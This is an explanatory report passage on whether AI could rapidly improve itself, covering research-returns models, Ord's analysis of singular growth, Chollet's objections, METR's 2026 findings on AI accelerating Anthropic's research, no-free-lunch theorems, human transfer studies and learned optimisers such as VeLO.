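Research can also slow down because good ideas become harder to find. Economists who study AI measure this with research returns, r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software that is twice as efficient does the same work with half the computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of research needed, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

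If twice as many researchers do twice as much research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 32 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 25 days |

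Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argued from the past rate of improvement in AI algorithms that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a middle estimate of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The ends of that range are the extreme values in the table, so it covers outcomes from near-stagnation to a doubling every few weeks.

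The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists found similar patterns in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole, where research effort rose enormously but growth did not.

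Ideas can become harder to find even when r is above 1, as they did in chips. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of density, an r of about five. Ideas also became harder to find across the whole US economy, where Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about a third. The high r in chips could not produce a runaway loop, because chips didn't do the research themselves.

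Estimates for AI depend heavily on how much research relies on computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* contains a rough calculation for an AI laboratory, using annual growth rates of 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for researchers and 1.1 for software efficiency. It gives computing power two thirds of the weight as a research input, so the combined input grows at about 1.15. Dividing software efficiency growth by this figure gives an r of about 0.96. But AI systems doing research would increase only the labour, which has a third of the weight, so the effective r falls to about 0.3. The post calls for direct tests, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. The effects of labour and computing power are hard to separate in past data because laboratories hired people and bought chips at the same time.

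### Ord's analysis of explosive growth

Ord's main question is whether a feedback loop of this kind could approach a vertical asymptote, a date before which ability passes every finite level. Ord starts with the usual equation, in which A is some measure of ability:

rate of increase of A = k × A^p

Here k is a constant. Ord calls the exponent r, but this report calls it p because it isn't the same as research returns. If p is 1, A grows exponentially. If p is between 0 and 1, A grows more slowly than exponentially but faster than linearly. If p is above 1, A has a vertical asymptote. For example, with p = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of 1, A reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it would be infinite at time 1. Ord calls this singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the curve could still describe much of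 the rise well.

A common economic model leads to this equation. Let L be research labour:

rate of increase of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, L is the available computing power C times the software's efficiency A. Substituting C × A for L changes the exponent of A to 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ > β. Research returns r equal λ/β in this model, so this condition is equivalent to r > 1.

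In this equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Ord shows that other equations behave differently. Write f(A) for the rate of increase at each level of ability. Each small rise dA takes time dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the total time to climb from the starting level A₀ to any height:

time to reach height H = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to H

If this total stays finite however great H becomes, there is an asymptote. This happens with f(A) = A² but not with f(A) = A × log A, for which A grows as A₀^(e^t). Starting from about 2.7, A then reaches 15 at time 1, about 1,600 at time 2 and more than 500 million at time 3. This is far faster than exponential growth, yet A is finite at every date. Ord thinks such a formula could apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew, but he considers this a narrow possibility as long as growth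 is continuous.

The possibility becomes much wider when improvement comes in rounds. An AI company designs and trains a model, then uses it to help build the next. If A_n is the ability after n rounds:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the sequence goes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. The same formula that produced infinity at time 1 now gives a finite number after any finite number of rounds, because each round adds a finite amount.

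An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time, T_n, and proves that A has a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on meet the first condition, since their total is 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit, although very slowly. If generation times fall as 1/n, there is no asymptote even when each round multiplies A by 2^A. If they fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is an asymptote even when the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

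Ord's illustration comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and they also do the research that makes them faster. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years the speed would be infinite. This could happen only if new generations of chips could eventually arrive within a second of each other.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the prompts and code around a model can take seconds, but improving a model's initial training takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops also change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower loops make progress too.

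If ability doubles in every round, and rounds take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, then one month each, the system completes 16 rounds in two years and becomes about 65,000 times as capable. If every round took six months, it would complete four and become 16 times as capable. But once rounds stop getting shorter, growth is exponential. Ord therefore expects that an intelligence explosion might begin with exponential growth at human speed, rise faster than exponentially while AI shortens the rounds, continue as much faster exponential growth, and then level off at some ceiling.

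No one could identify such an explosion from a short run of measurements. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and this pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which has no vertical asymptote. Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times. He also stresses that growth can be dangerous without being singular, since AI that made research steadily ten times as fast would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year.

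### Chollet's case against explosive self-improvement

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that improving a machine's intelligence would not set off a runaway process. He thought people owe most of their abilities to things outside their brains, including language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon reach their limits. He also denied that any intelligence is truly general, since every mind is suited to the kinds of problem it developed to solve.

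Chollet also argued from history. Science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists make more discoveries. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, although far more people worked on it in the later period. He attributed this to problems getting harder, large groups spending more effort on communication, and other parts of a system becoming bottlenecks whenever one part improves quickly.

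Yudkowsky replied later that year that some minds clearly deal with a wider range of problems than others; humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. His older point that science has not changed the basic design of scientists' brains also challenges the historical argument. If AI systems that do research could improve such systems, they would be changing the researchers' basic design, which stayed fixed in Chollet's example.

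Chollet may be right that surroundings put a ceiling on ability, but his argument doesn't show that the ceiling is near. Human ability is limited by skull size, the energy a body can spare and lifespan, none of which applies to a machine. Ord notes that growth could cover many orders of magnitude before it levels off, and that it could also stop well short of perfect rationality.

Bottlenecks are a stronger part of Chollet's case, but AI may be able to ease some of them. Eth and Davidson examined the months it takes to train a new model and the computing power that experiments need. Better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so they argue that software progress could keep reducing these requirements. In the 100-day cycle, this would shorten the 30 days of waiting as well as the 70 days of work. It would help less with building chip factories or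 with getting data that requires waiting, such as whether a five-year forecast was right.

### AI's contribution to AI research in late 2026

Evidence from inside the AI company Anthropic became available in November 2026, after an 11-week examination by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

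The estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

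Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

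Anthropic's own statements moved towards the same figure. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

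A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Overall progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If only software progress speeds up, it has to become more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times after allowing for uncertainty.
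2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the software speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, though self-reports are weak evidence.

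If AI has made research labour ten times as productive and overall progress has doubled, progress could be approaching a hard limit or could continue to accelerate. If each research cycle requires fixed amounts of thinking and experimenting, one after the other, as in Amdahl's law, labour must have taken up about 56% of the original cycle, and progress can never exceed 2.25 times its original pace. In a model like Cotra's, with software providing half of all progress and before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, a tenfold increase in labour also roughly doubles the pace, but a hundredfold increase would make it 5.5 times as fast. The two models would give clearly different results only after labour became much more than ten times as productive.

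Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He thought METR's findings showed that the first link was much stronger than he had believed. He also took them as evidence against economists who had expected a shortage of computing power to block almost any benefit from extra labour. But he still found it plausible that computing power would become the bottleneck a little later, and concluded that whether progress would accelerate "could go either way".

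METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in human working time, that models complete half the time. In its original results, this length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement than on coding. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. If choosing what to investigate remains slow, it could limit how fast the whole research cycle runs.

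Forecasters disagree about how far these trends will extend to research as a whole. Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's projection that Anthropic's AI could lead its internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths extrapolated from AI benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those observed at Google, and Naam found that the gap was growing. These figures are evidence against forecasts that use benchmark results to estimate how much research AI can do alone, though AI can still speed up researchers who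 divide their work into short tasks.

### Other explanations for faster progress

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that higher levels of learning are improving, because more chips, data or staff would also speed it up. METR's finding about training compute makes more chips a less likely explanation at Anthropic. But Davidson thinks part of the recent speed-up came from gains that were easier to make, especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Those easier gains can run out without any change in how well researchers or machines look for improvements.

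A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the overall growth rate rose towards Anthropic's. A trend line through the best AI models can bend upwards in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

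Measured progress also depends on the choice of scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of progress measured by task length may partly reflect a range of tasks of similar difficulty.

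Even when AI causes the speed-up, it may be doing the same kind of research faster instead of finding better ways to do research. If a model writes the code for a level-2 search in an hour instead of a day, researchers complete more searches, but they may still choose and compare ideas as before. Similarly, if someone else made all her flashcards, the student preparing for her exam would study more each week without getting better at finding study methods.

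A controlled trial can at least separate the AI's contribution from other changes. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people either an older AI model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since everyone worked on the same task, easier problems can't explain the difference. But human research, computing power, data and earlier AI all helped produce the newer model, and the trial did not separate their contributions.

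## When lessons about learning carry over to new tasks

A model that speeds up work on one training script may not speed up other research. Whether learning to learn improves performance in general depends on transfer, which means using what was learned on some tasks to do better on different ones. In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results that seem to rule out any general gain. According to these "no-free-lunch" theorems, no learner does better than any other on average over all possible tasks.

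### Two untried bowls of oats

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with a learner that predicts whether a bowl of oats will be tasty based on whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. These three features give eight kinds of bowl. The learner has tried six kinds, and none was tasty. Each of the other two could be tasty or not, so there are four possibilities.

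Learner A expects the pattern to continue and predicts that neither bowl will be tasty. Learner B expects a reversal and predicts that both will be.

| Truth about the two untried bowls | A's mistakes | B's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| neither tasty | 0 | 2 |
| only the first tasty | 1 | 1 |
| only the second tasty | 1 | 1 |
| both tasty | 2 | 0 |
| average | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of predictions also averages one mistake, the same as tossing a coin.

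A level-2 learner could try to do better by choosing between A and B. The usual method is cross-validation, which hides some of the known results and keeps the learner that predicts them best. Here it would choose A in all four rows, because the six known results don't change from row to row, so it would also average one mistake, as Giraud-Carrier (2008) points out in *Metalearning*. A level-3 learner that compares ways of choosing has only the same six results to work with. A stack with any number of levels is still one rule that turns data into predictions, and the theorem covers all such rules. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the same point about any procedure for choosing procedures.

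Level 2 usually also has results from earlier tasks, but the theorem still applies. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two professors who each design a search method for every problem they receive. Professor Smith's methods have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far. One forecaster expects Smith to keep winning, and another expects Jones to start winning. Averaged over all possible universes, the two forecasters do equally well, even if Jones always searches at random.

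### What the theorems leave open

The equal averages depend on giving every possibility the same weight. A learner's expected number of mistakes is:

sum, over all possible tasks, of (probability of the task) × (mistakes on it)

If "neither tasty" has a probability of 0.7 and the other rows 0.1 each, A makes 0.4 mistakes on average and B makes 1.6. If "both tasty" has the 0.7 instead, A averages 1.6 mistakes and B averages 0.4. Performance therefore depends on how well a learner fits the tasks it meets.

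In his later work, Wolpert's main lesson is that anyone who prefers one learner to another is relying on an assumption about which tasks will arise, often without stating it. He weights all tasks equally as a mathematical tool, without claiming that they are equally likely. His example is anti-cross-validation, which chooses the learner that did worst on held-out data. Nobody would use it, and Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct tasks on which it beats ordinary cross-validation. But he argues that no one has formally stated the assumption about the world that makes ordinary cross-validation better.

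Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the equal weights deserve more suspicion. If all four rows are equally likely whatever the first six bowls were like, then experience gives no information about new cases, and the theorem shows only that all learners perform equally well where learning is impossible. Wolpert had answered that the real weights may be unequal, but that all learners still perform equally well when averaged over every possible set of weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this repeats the assumption one level up. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, shows how with a small calculation. If an event's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely, the event's overall probability is one half, which is the equal weighting again.

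A weaker theorem holds regardless of this dispute because it doesn't average over tasks. Every learner does badly on some task that another learner would do well on. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked proof. *Neuromodulated Meta-Learning* (2024) applies the result to meta-learners. If a meta-learner sees fewer than half of the possible cases, then on some task that has a perfect solution, it has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting an eighth or more of the cases wrong. Meta-learning therefore can't produce a learner that succeeds on every task, but it could still produce one that succeeds on nearly every task people care about.

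*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, covers sets of equally likely search problems. All search methods have the same average performance on such a set if and only if shuffling the scores among the possible answers always gives another problem in the set. Sets of real problems seldom have this property. In the one-weight example, step sizes of 0.49 and 0.5 give similar results. A random shuffle would destroy this similarity between nearby step sizes, which lets a search narrow in on the best value.

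### Assuming that future tasks resemble past ones

Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost replied to the theorems in 2005 by separating two assumptions. The weak assumption is that some tasks occur more often than others. The strong assumption is that people know, at least roughly, which tasks those are. Designing a good algorithm by hand requires the strong assumption. They argued that meta-learning can start from the weak one and estimate from experience which tasks are common.

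The weak assumption isn't enough, because unequal weights could favour any learner. The estimate is useful only if future tasks resemble past ones. Giraud-Carrier accepts this as the one assumption that science and daily life can't do without, as when people cross a bridge because bridges have held before.

If method A beat method B on 80 of 100 past tasks, and the next task is a random draw from the same source, A has roughly an 80% chance of winning again, with a standard error of about four percentage points. Liu and Guyon (2021), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, study this case, in which all tasks come independently from one fixed distribution. If the source changes, A's record may have no predictive value. *Do you believe in induction?*, a summary of a talk by Provost, concedes that success on the last hundred problems may not be evidence of success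 on the next.

Choosing among existing learners also can't help on tasks where all of them fail. Giraud-Carrier reports an experiment on all 256 ways of labelling eight cases, the same setup as the bowls of oats. Seven of the 26 learning algorithms could together handle every task that any of the 26 could, but none beat chance on the remaining nine tasks. A level-2 system that only selects among algorithms would have gained nothing from the other 19, and would have needed a new kind of learner for those nine tasks.

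### Choosing by track record

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends choosing prediction methods by their track record without assuming that the future resembles the past. His proposal, meta-induction, applies to a forecaster who makes a long series of predictions and can see what several other methods predict each time.

Copying whichever method has the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose the forecaster has two methods, A and B, and copies A whenever they are tied. A is wrong on the first round and B is right, so the forecaster switches to B. On the second round B is wrong and A is right, which ties the scores again. If this pattern repeats, the forecaster is always wrong even though each method is right half the time.

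Schurz's preferred version avoids this by averaging the methods' predictions, with more weight on those that have done better. Mathematicians have proved guarantees for such averages. With one standard weighting rule, when errors are scored from 0 to 1 by their distance from the outcome, the average error over n predictions exceeds that of the best of K methods by at most:

√(ln K / 2n)

With ten methods, the limit is about 0.11 after 100 predictions and 0.011 after 10,000. It holds for every sequence of events, including one designed to mislead the forecaster.

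The guarantee is compatible with the theorems because it concerns how well the forecaster does relative to the methods it can copy. If those methods all guess at random, the forecaster in effect does too. Schurz accepts this limit and a small short-run loss. In return, the forecaster does well whenever one of its methods does, and avoids heavy losses when none of them works.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, agrees that such guarantees are a kind of free lunch but denies that they justify induction. He objects that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom change them after a single result, so a guarantee about constant reweighting has little bearing on how they work. He also argues that, under standard decision theory, doing well compared with particular rivals is no reason to prefer a method.

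The guarantee means that a bootstrapping system can avoid doing much worse over a long run than the best of its old methods, if it keeps them and weights them by their results. It can improve further only if something adds better methods to the pool.

### Fitting the practice range too closely

A learner overfits to a task distribution when it relies on features of its practice tasks that tasks outside the distribution don't share. It may do very well on new tasks from the same distribution, so testing it on more of them won't reveal the problem. Meta-overfitting, by contrast, does show up on those tasks.

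The problem can recur at every level. In the one-weight example, a step size of 0.5 suited a whole family of tasks. Suppose a level-3 system practises on that family and on another whose loss is twice as steep, where the best step size is 0.25. It learns to search only between 0.2 and 0.6, so it quickly finds a good value for either family. It is then given a family five times as steep as the first, where the best step size is 0.1. At 0.2 the weight jumps back and forth forever without getting closer to its target, and at every larger value the error grows. The improved search fails, whereas the slow search that began at 0.01 would have succeeded in ten trials.

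The system had seen many tasks, but they came from only two families. Each level needs its own kind of variety, so higher levels are more likely to overfit in this way unless the system gets more varied experience as levels are added. Looser assumptions can also make them less likely to overfit. For example, a level-3 rule to try values across several powers of ten would have worked on all three families.

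People who develop learning methods face the same risk. Giraud-Carrier notes that researchers usually test new algorithms on a few well-known datasets, which implicitly assumes that those datasets represent real tasks. No one can check this assumption, because no one has a description of real tasks to compare them with. If researchers keep the methods that score best on these datasets, their own level-3 work can overfit to them, even when each method is tested on data it has not seen.

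Many meta-learning methods treat old and new tasks as draws from one larger distribution, so that techniques for familiar tasks also work on new ones. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls this the "meta-learning dream" and doubts that it will work for an important class of AI problems.

### Generality against power

Learning methods face a trade-off between how many tasks they can handle and how quickly they learn each one. Similarly, advice that applies everywhere gives little guidance in any one case. "Check your assumptions" is good advice in medicine and in plumbing, but a plumber also needs to know which assumptions usually fail.

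*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compares ordinary neural networks, which can learn many kinds of task but need a lot of data, with meta-trained networks, which have already trained on one kind of task and can learn new examples of it from little data. In one experiment, both had to learn how several inputs combined to produce several outputs. The ordinary networks learned the strongest patterns first and the weak ones much later. The meta-trained networks learned nearly all of them together, because their earlier training had built in suitable assumptions about that kind of task.

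The trade-off between specialising and staying general can be small. A learner that must identify one of 1,000 equally likely rules by yes-or-no questions needs about ten questions. If experience suggests that only ten of the rules ever occur, a specialist that considers just those needs three or four, but it never finds the answer if the rule is one of the other 990. A more cautious learner assigns half its probability to those ten rules and spreads the rest over the others. It needs about 4.3 questions to identify one of the ten, roughly one more than the specialist, and about 11 to identify any other rule. However, it still has to keep track of all 1,000 rules.

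A general learner can also be powerful if tasks share structure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the world is "massively structured" and that a general learner can exploit this without knowing in advance what kind of structure it will meet. Its model is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) describes this as a bias towards structured problems in general, without favouring any one class of them.

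Wolpert replies that this assumes tasks with short descriptions are more common, which the theorems allow. He is right about the logic, but the assumption is much weaker than one about oats or step sizes, and the success of science gives some reason to accept it. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and practical approximations need more specific assumptions to finish in a reasonable time. A learner gains those assumptions from experience with particular kinds of task, and they may fail on other kinds.

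### What carries over in people

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, to tasks much like the practised one, from far transfer, to tasks that share little with it. The best-studied case is working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. Trainees typically practise memory exercises for some weeks, then they and a control group take tests of memory, reasoning or school subjects. Researchers report the difference between the groups in standard deviations, as an effect size called g. With a g of 0.5, the average trainee does better than about 69% of the control group.

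*Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments on such training and found an effect size (g) of 0.46 on memory tasks like the practised ones, but only 0.12 on less similar skills such as reasoning and mathematics. Effects were smaller in the better-designed experiments, which assigned children at random and gave the control group another activity. Sala and Gobet's 2020 analysis of 41 studies found that gains on memory tests were proportional to how closely each test resembled the training.

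In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of working-memory training, video games, music, chess and exercise games. After they corrected for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, the average far transfer was zero. The result was similar across types of training and age groups. They concluded that a lack of generalisation is a constant feature of human cognition.

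That conclusion may be too broad, because most of these programmes last only weeks or months. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) analysed 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. Part of that gain may be near transfer, because intelligence tests include some skills that schools teach, such as vocabulary and arithmetic. Still, years of varied study appear to have wider effects than weeks spent practising one exercise.

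Teaching people how to study has larger effects. *Effectiveness of Learning Strategy Instruction on Academic Performance* (Donker, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) pooled 58 studies in primary and secondary schools, in which pupils learned strategies such as planning their work and checking their understanding. The average effect size (g) was 1.25 for writing, 0.73 for science, 0.66 for mathematics and 0.36 for reading comprehension. These are level-2 gains, like the student's when she switches to self-testing.

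But the tests usually covered the subject in which pupils had practised the strategies, and effects were larger on tests the researchers had written than on independent ones. The most useful strategies also differed from subject to subject. In an earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies, Hattie, Biggs and Purdie (1996) recommended teaching strategies within the subject where pupils will use them, except for the simplest memory techniques. The evidence is therefore much stronger for learning to learn within a subject, such as mathematics or writing, than for learning to learn in general.

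People who try to train their own general reasoning disagree about whether it helps. Supporters point to habits that seem useful on any unfamiliar problem, such as stating the goal, splitting a skill into parts and looking for quick feedback. They add that a skill can be valuable without far transfer if it applies in many places, as arithmetic does in science, engineering and business. Sceptics reply that different fields share only a small part of such a habit. They argue that breaking a problem into parts produces too many options unless one knows the field well enough to discard most of them, so they expect the benefits of practising the general part to diminish quickly. Some sceptics think such habits prevent poor work more than they improve the best work, and that scientific discoveries depend more on luck and on many people searching in different places.

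Neither side has offered measurements, but the studies of schools and memory training fit the sceptics' view better. These studies don't settle what machines can do, because training doesn't change the basic design of a person's brain, and a few weeks of practice provides far less experience than a machine can get from millions of varied tasks.

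## How learned learning algorithms compare with hand-designed ones

Researchers have given machines this kind of varied experience and compared the resulting learning algorithms with hand-designed ones. These comparisons are the most direct test of level 2. They also matter for every higher level, because a better way of finding learning algorithms is of little use if the algorithms it finds do worse than those already in use.

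### Training an optimiser

A learned optimiser replaces a formula such as Adam's with a small neural network. For each weight of the model being trained, the network receives the current gradient, averages of recent gradients and other statistics, and outputs the change to that weight.

The learned optimiser that took the most computation to train is VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, built at Google. One round of its training went as follows:

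1. A computer drew a batch of tasks at random, each with its own network, data and loss.
2. It made small random changes to VeLO's own weights and let each altered version train the networks from start to finish.
3. It compared the final losses.
4. It moved VeLO's weights in the direction that had lowered those losses.

Comparing finished runs takes a lot of computation but avoids short-horizon bias. VeLO developed a step-size schedule that the researchers had not programmed, with signs of a gradual start and smaller steps towards the end, much like the schedules experts set by hand.

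### Optimisers that train one another

In step 4, another optimiser turns the results into changes to VeLO's weights, and researchers normally use a hand-designed one such as Adam. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, had already tried using learned optimisers for this step. They started with ten networks with random weights and let them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of the ten on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimiser training it.

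At first the networks learned slowly or diverged. After several days they matched Adam with one step size for all tasks. Progress then sped up because better optimisers were now doing the training. The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, and by the end the optimisers beat Adam even when Adam had a separately tuned step size for each task.

The loop clearly worked in this experiment, and the improvers got better at improving. But they began as random networks, which are very poor improvers, so some acceleration was almost certain once they became competent. The experiment didn't include a comparison population trained by Adam, so it can't show whether self-training led to better optimisers than ordinary training would have. The test tasks also came from the same distribution as the training tasks.

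The VeLO team later tried the loop with a much stronger optimiser. In three small tests of training other learned optimisers, VeLO matched or beat Adam in two and diverged in the third. The team then used VeLO on about 4,000 machines to train a new copy of its own design from scratch. The copy improved at first but diverged after about 500 updates. VeLO did successfully train an older, simpler design. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimisers were out of reach at the time, because training an optimiser was too unlike the tasks VeLO had been trained on.

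The loop therefore depends on transfer, because a system can be very good at training image classifiers without being good at improving an optimiser.

### VeLO's results and an independent test

VeLO's developers first tested it on 83 tasks similar to its practice tasks, each small enough to finish on one chip within an hour. They counted how many steps Adam, with a tuned step size, needed to reach the same loss as VeLO. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, more than four times as fast on about half and more than 16 times as fast on about a seventh. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 runs that each used different settings of NAdamW, a relative of Adam.

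The advantage shrank or disappeared on tasks further from its practice range:

- **Model size:** VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with eight billion, it did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimiser that used a quarter as much data per step.
- **Length of run:** On a network that predicts the chemical properties of materials, 46,000 steps with VeLO beat 184,000 steps with the usual optimiser. But when the team ran VeLO for 200,000 steps or more, the results became worse in absolute terms.
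- **Type of task:** VeLO had not practised on reinforcement learning. In one test with a simulated four-legged robot, the robot learned only to stand still.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four tasks from a standard benchmark: classifying images, predicting properties of molecules, reconstructing medical scans and predicting ad clicks. They compared it with five hand-designed optimisers at default settings. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecule task and the lowest loss on new data only on the image task.

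Rezk and colleagues also scored how quickly each optimiser reached a target, giving 1 to an optimiser that was fastest on every task. Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19 for targets on the training data, but Adam scored 0.24 and VeLO 0.71 for targets on new data. They suggest that VeLO may have done better on new data because it fitted the training data less closely, while its rivals overfitted.

VeLO's developers described it as free of hyperparameters, but the user has to enter the planned number of steps, and Rezk and colleagues found that this number needs tuning. When they entered 75% of the steps that the time limit allowed, VeLO reached the training target for advertisements but missed the one for molecules. When they entered the full number, it reached the target for molecules but missed the one for advertisements.

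These results make it harder to justify the computation used to train VeLO, which took 4,000 chip-months. An optimiser that halved the computation needed for training would save more than that only if it were used on work that would otherwise take over 8,000 chip-months. A speed-up that appears only on small, familiar tasks may never save that much.

### Learned optimisers in 2025 and 2026

The newer learned optimisers, which train in hours, also work on larger models. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 on four sets of eight-by-eight-pixel images, then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than any network used in its own training. It outperformed both VeLO and AdamW, a widely used version of Adam.

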